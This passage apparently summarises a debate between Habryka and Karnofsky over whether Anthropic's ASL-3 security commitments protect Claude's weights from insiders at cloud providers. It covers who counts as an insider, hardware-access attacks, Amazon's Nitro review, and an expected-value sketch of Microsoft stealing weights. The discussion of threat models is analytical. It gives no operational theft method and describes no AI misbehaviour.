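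Much of the argument was then about what "insider" meant. Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's own people, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had the relevant access. Habryka estimated that the exception would apply to 2,000 or 3,000 people if it covered everyone at the cloud companies who could get to the machines. Karnofsky had in mind people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't think thousands of people at the partners had that. He was unsure why the policy referred to systems instead, and said he would push for clearer wording.

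This narrower meaning weakened the scope defence, because an executive without authorised access to the weights would no longer count as a sophisticated insider, and the promise about espionage teams would apply again. Karnofsky guessed that such an executive would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but wasn't confident.

A commenter defended the cloud companies by citing NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro System, which found no gaps in its barriers to operator access. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long history of success. The two were partly discussing different threats, since a system can deny every employee a login and still be vulnerable to someone who opens the server. Evidence about Nitro also doesn't establish how secure Google's or Microsoft's machines are.

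They also disagreed about motive. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams that stole from partners. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. In an exchange that Habryka reproduced, Max Hodak objected that Microsoft would lose far more from being caught than it could gain.

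Habryka replied with a hypothetical. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, a theft raised the chance of that by ten percentage points, and the risk of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would be 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of the company's value. With *L* as the share of its value that Microsoft would lose if caught, the theft breaks even when

0.10 × *L* = 0.03, so *L* = 30%

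The bet is attractive only if exposure would cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value, and the calculation leaves out prison for the executives. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely, but argued that the RSP promised protection from certain kinds of attacker regardless of how motivated they were.

Neither side could prove its case from public documents. Habryka used a list of regions to infer where the weights were, and had no evidence about the protections on the machines there. Anthropic's staff said protections existed but couldn't describe them. Public documents also didn't show how many people at the cloud companies could reach the servers, or whether Claude ran inside any kind of TEE.

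The attacks published that autumn support Habryka's general claim about hardware access, at least for Intel and AMD servers, but they don't show that anyone could have used them unnoticed in an Amazon or Google data centre. Anthropic's two documents clearly set different standards. The white paper treats the service provider as an attacker from the start, while Karnofsky read the ASL-3 commitment as leaving a hostile executive at that provider out of scope.
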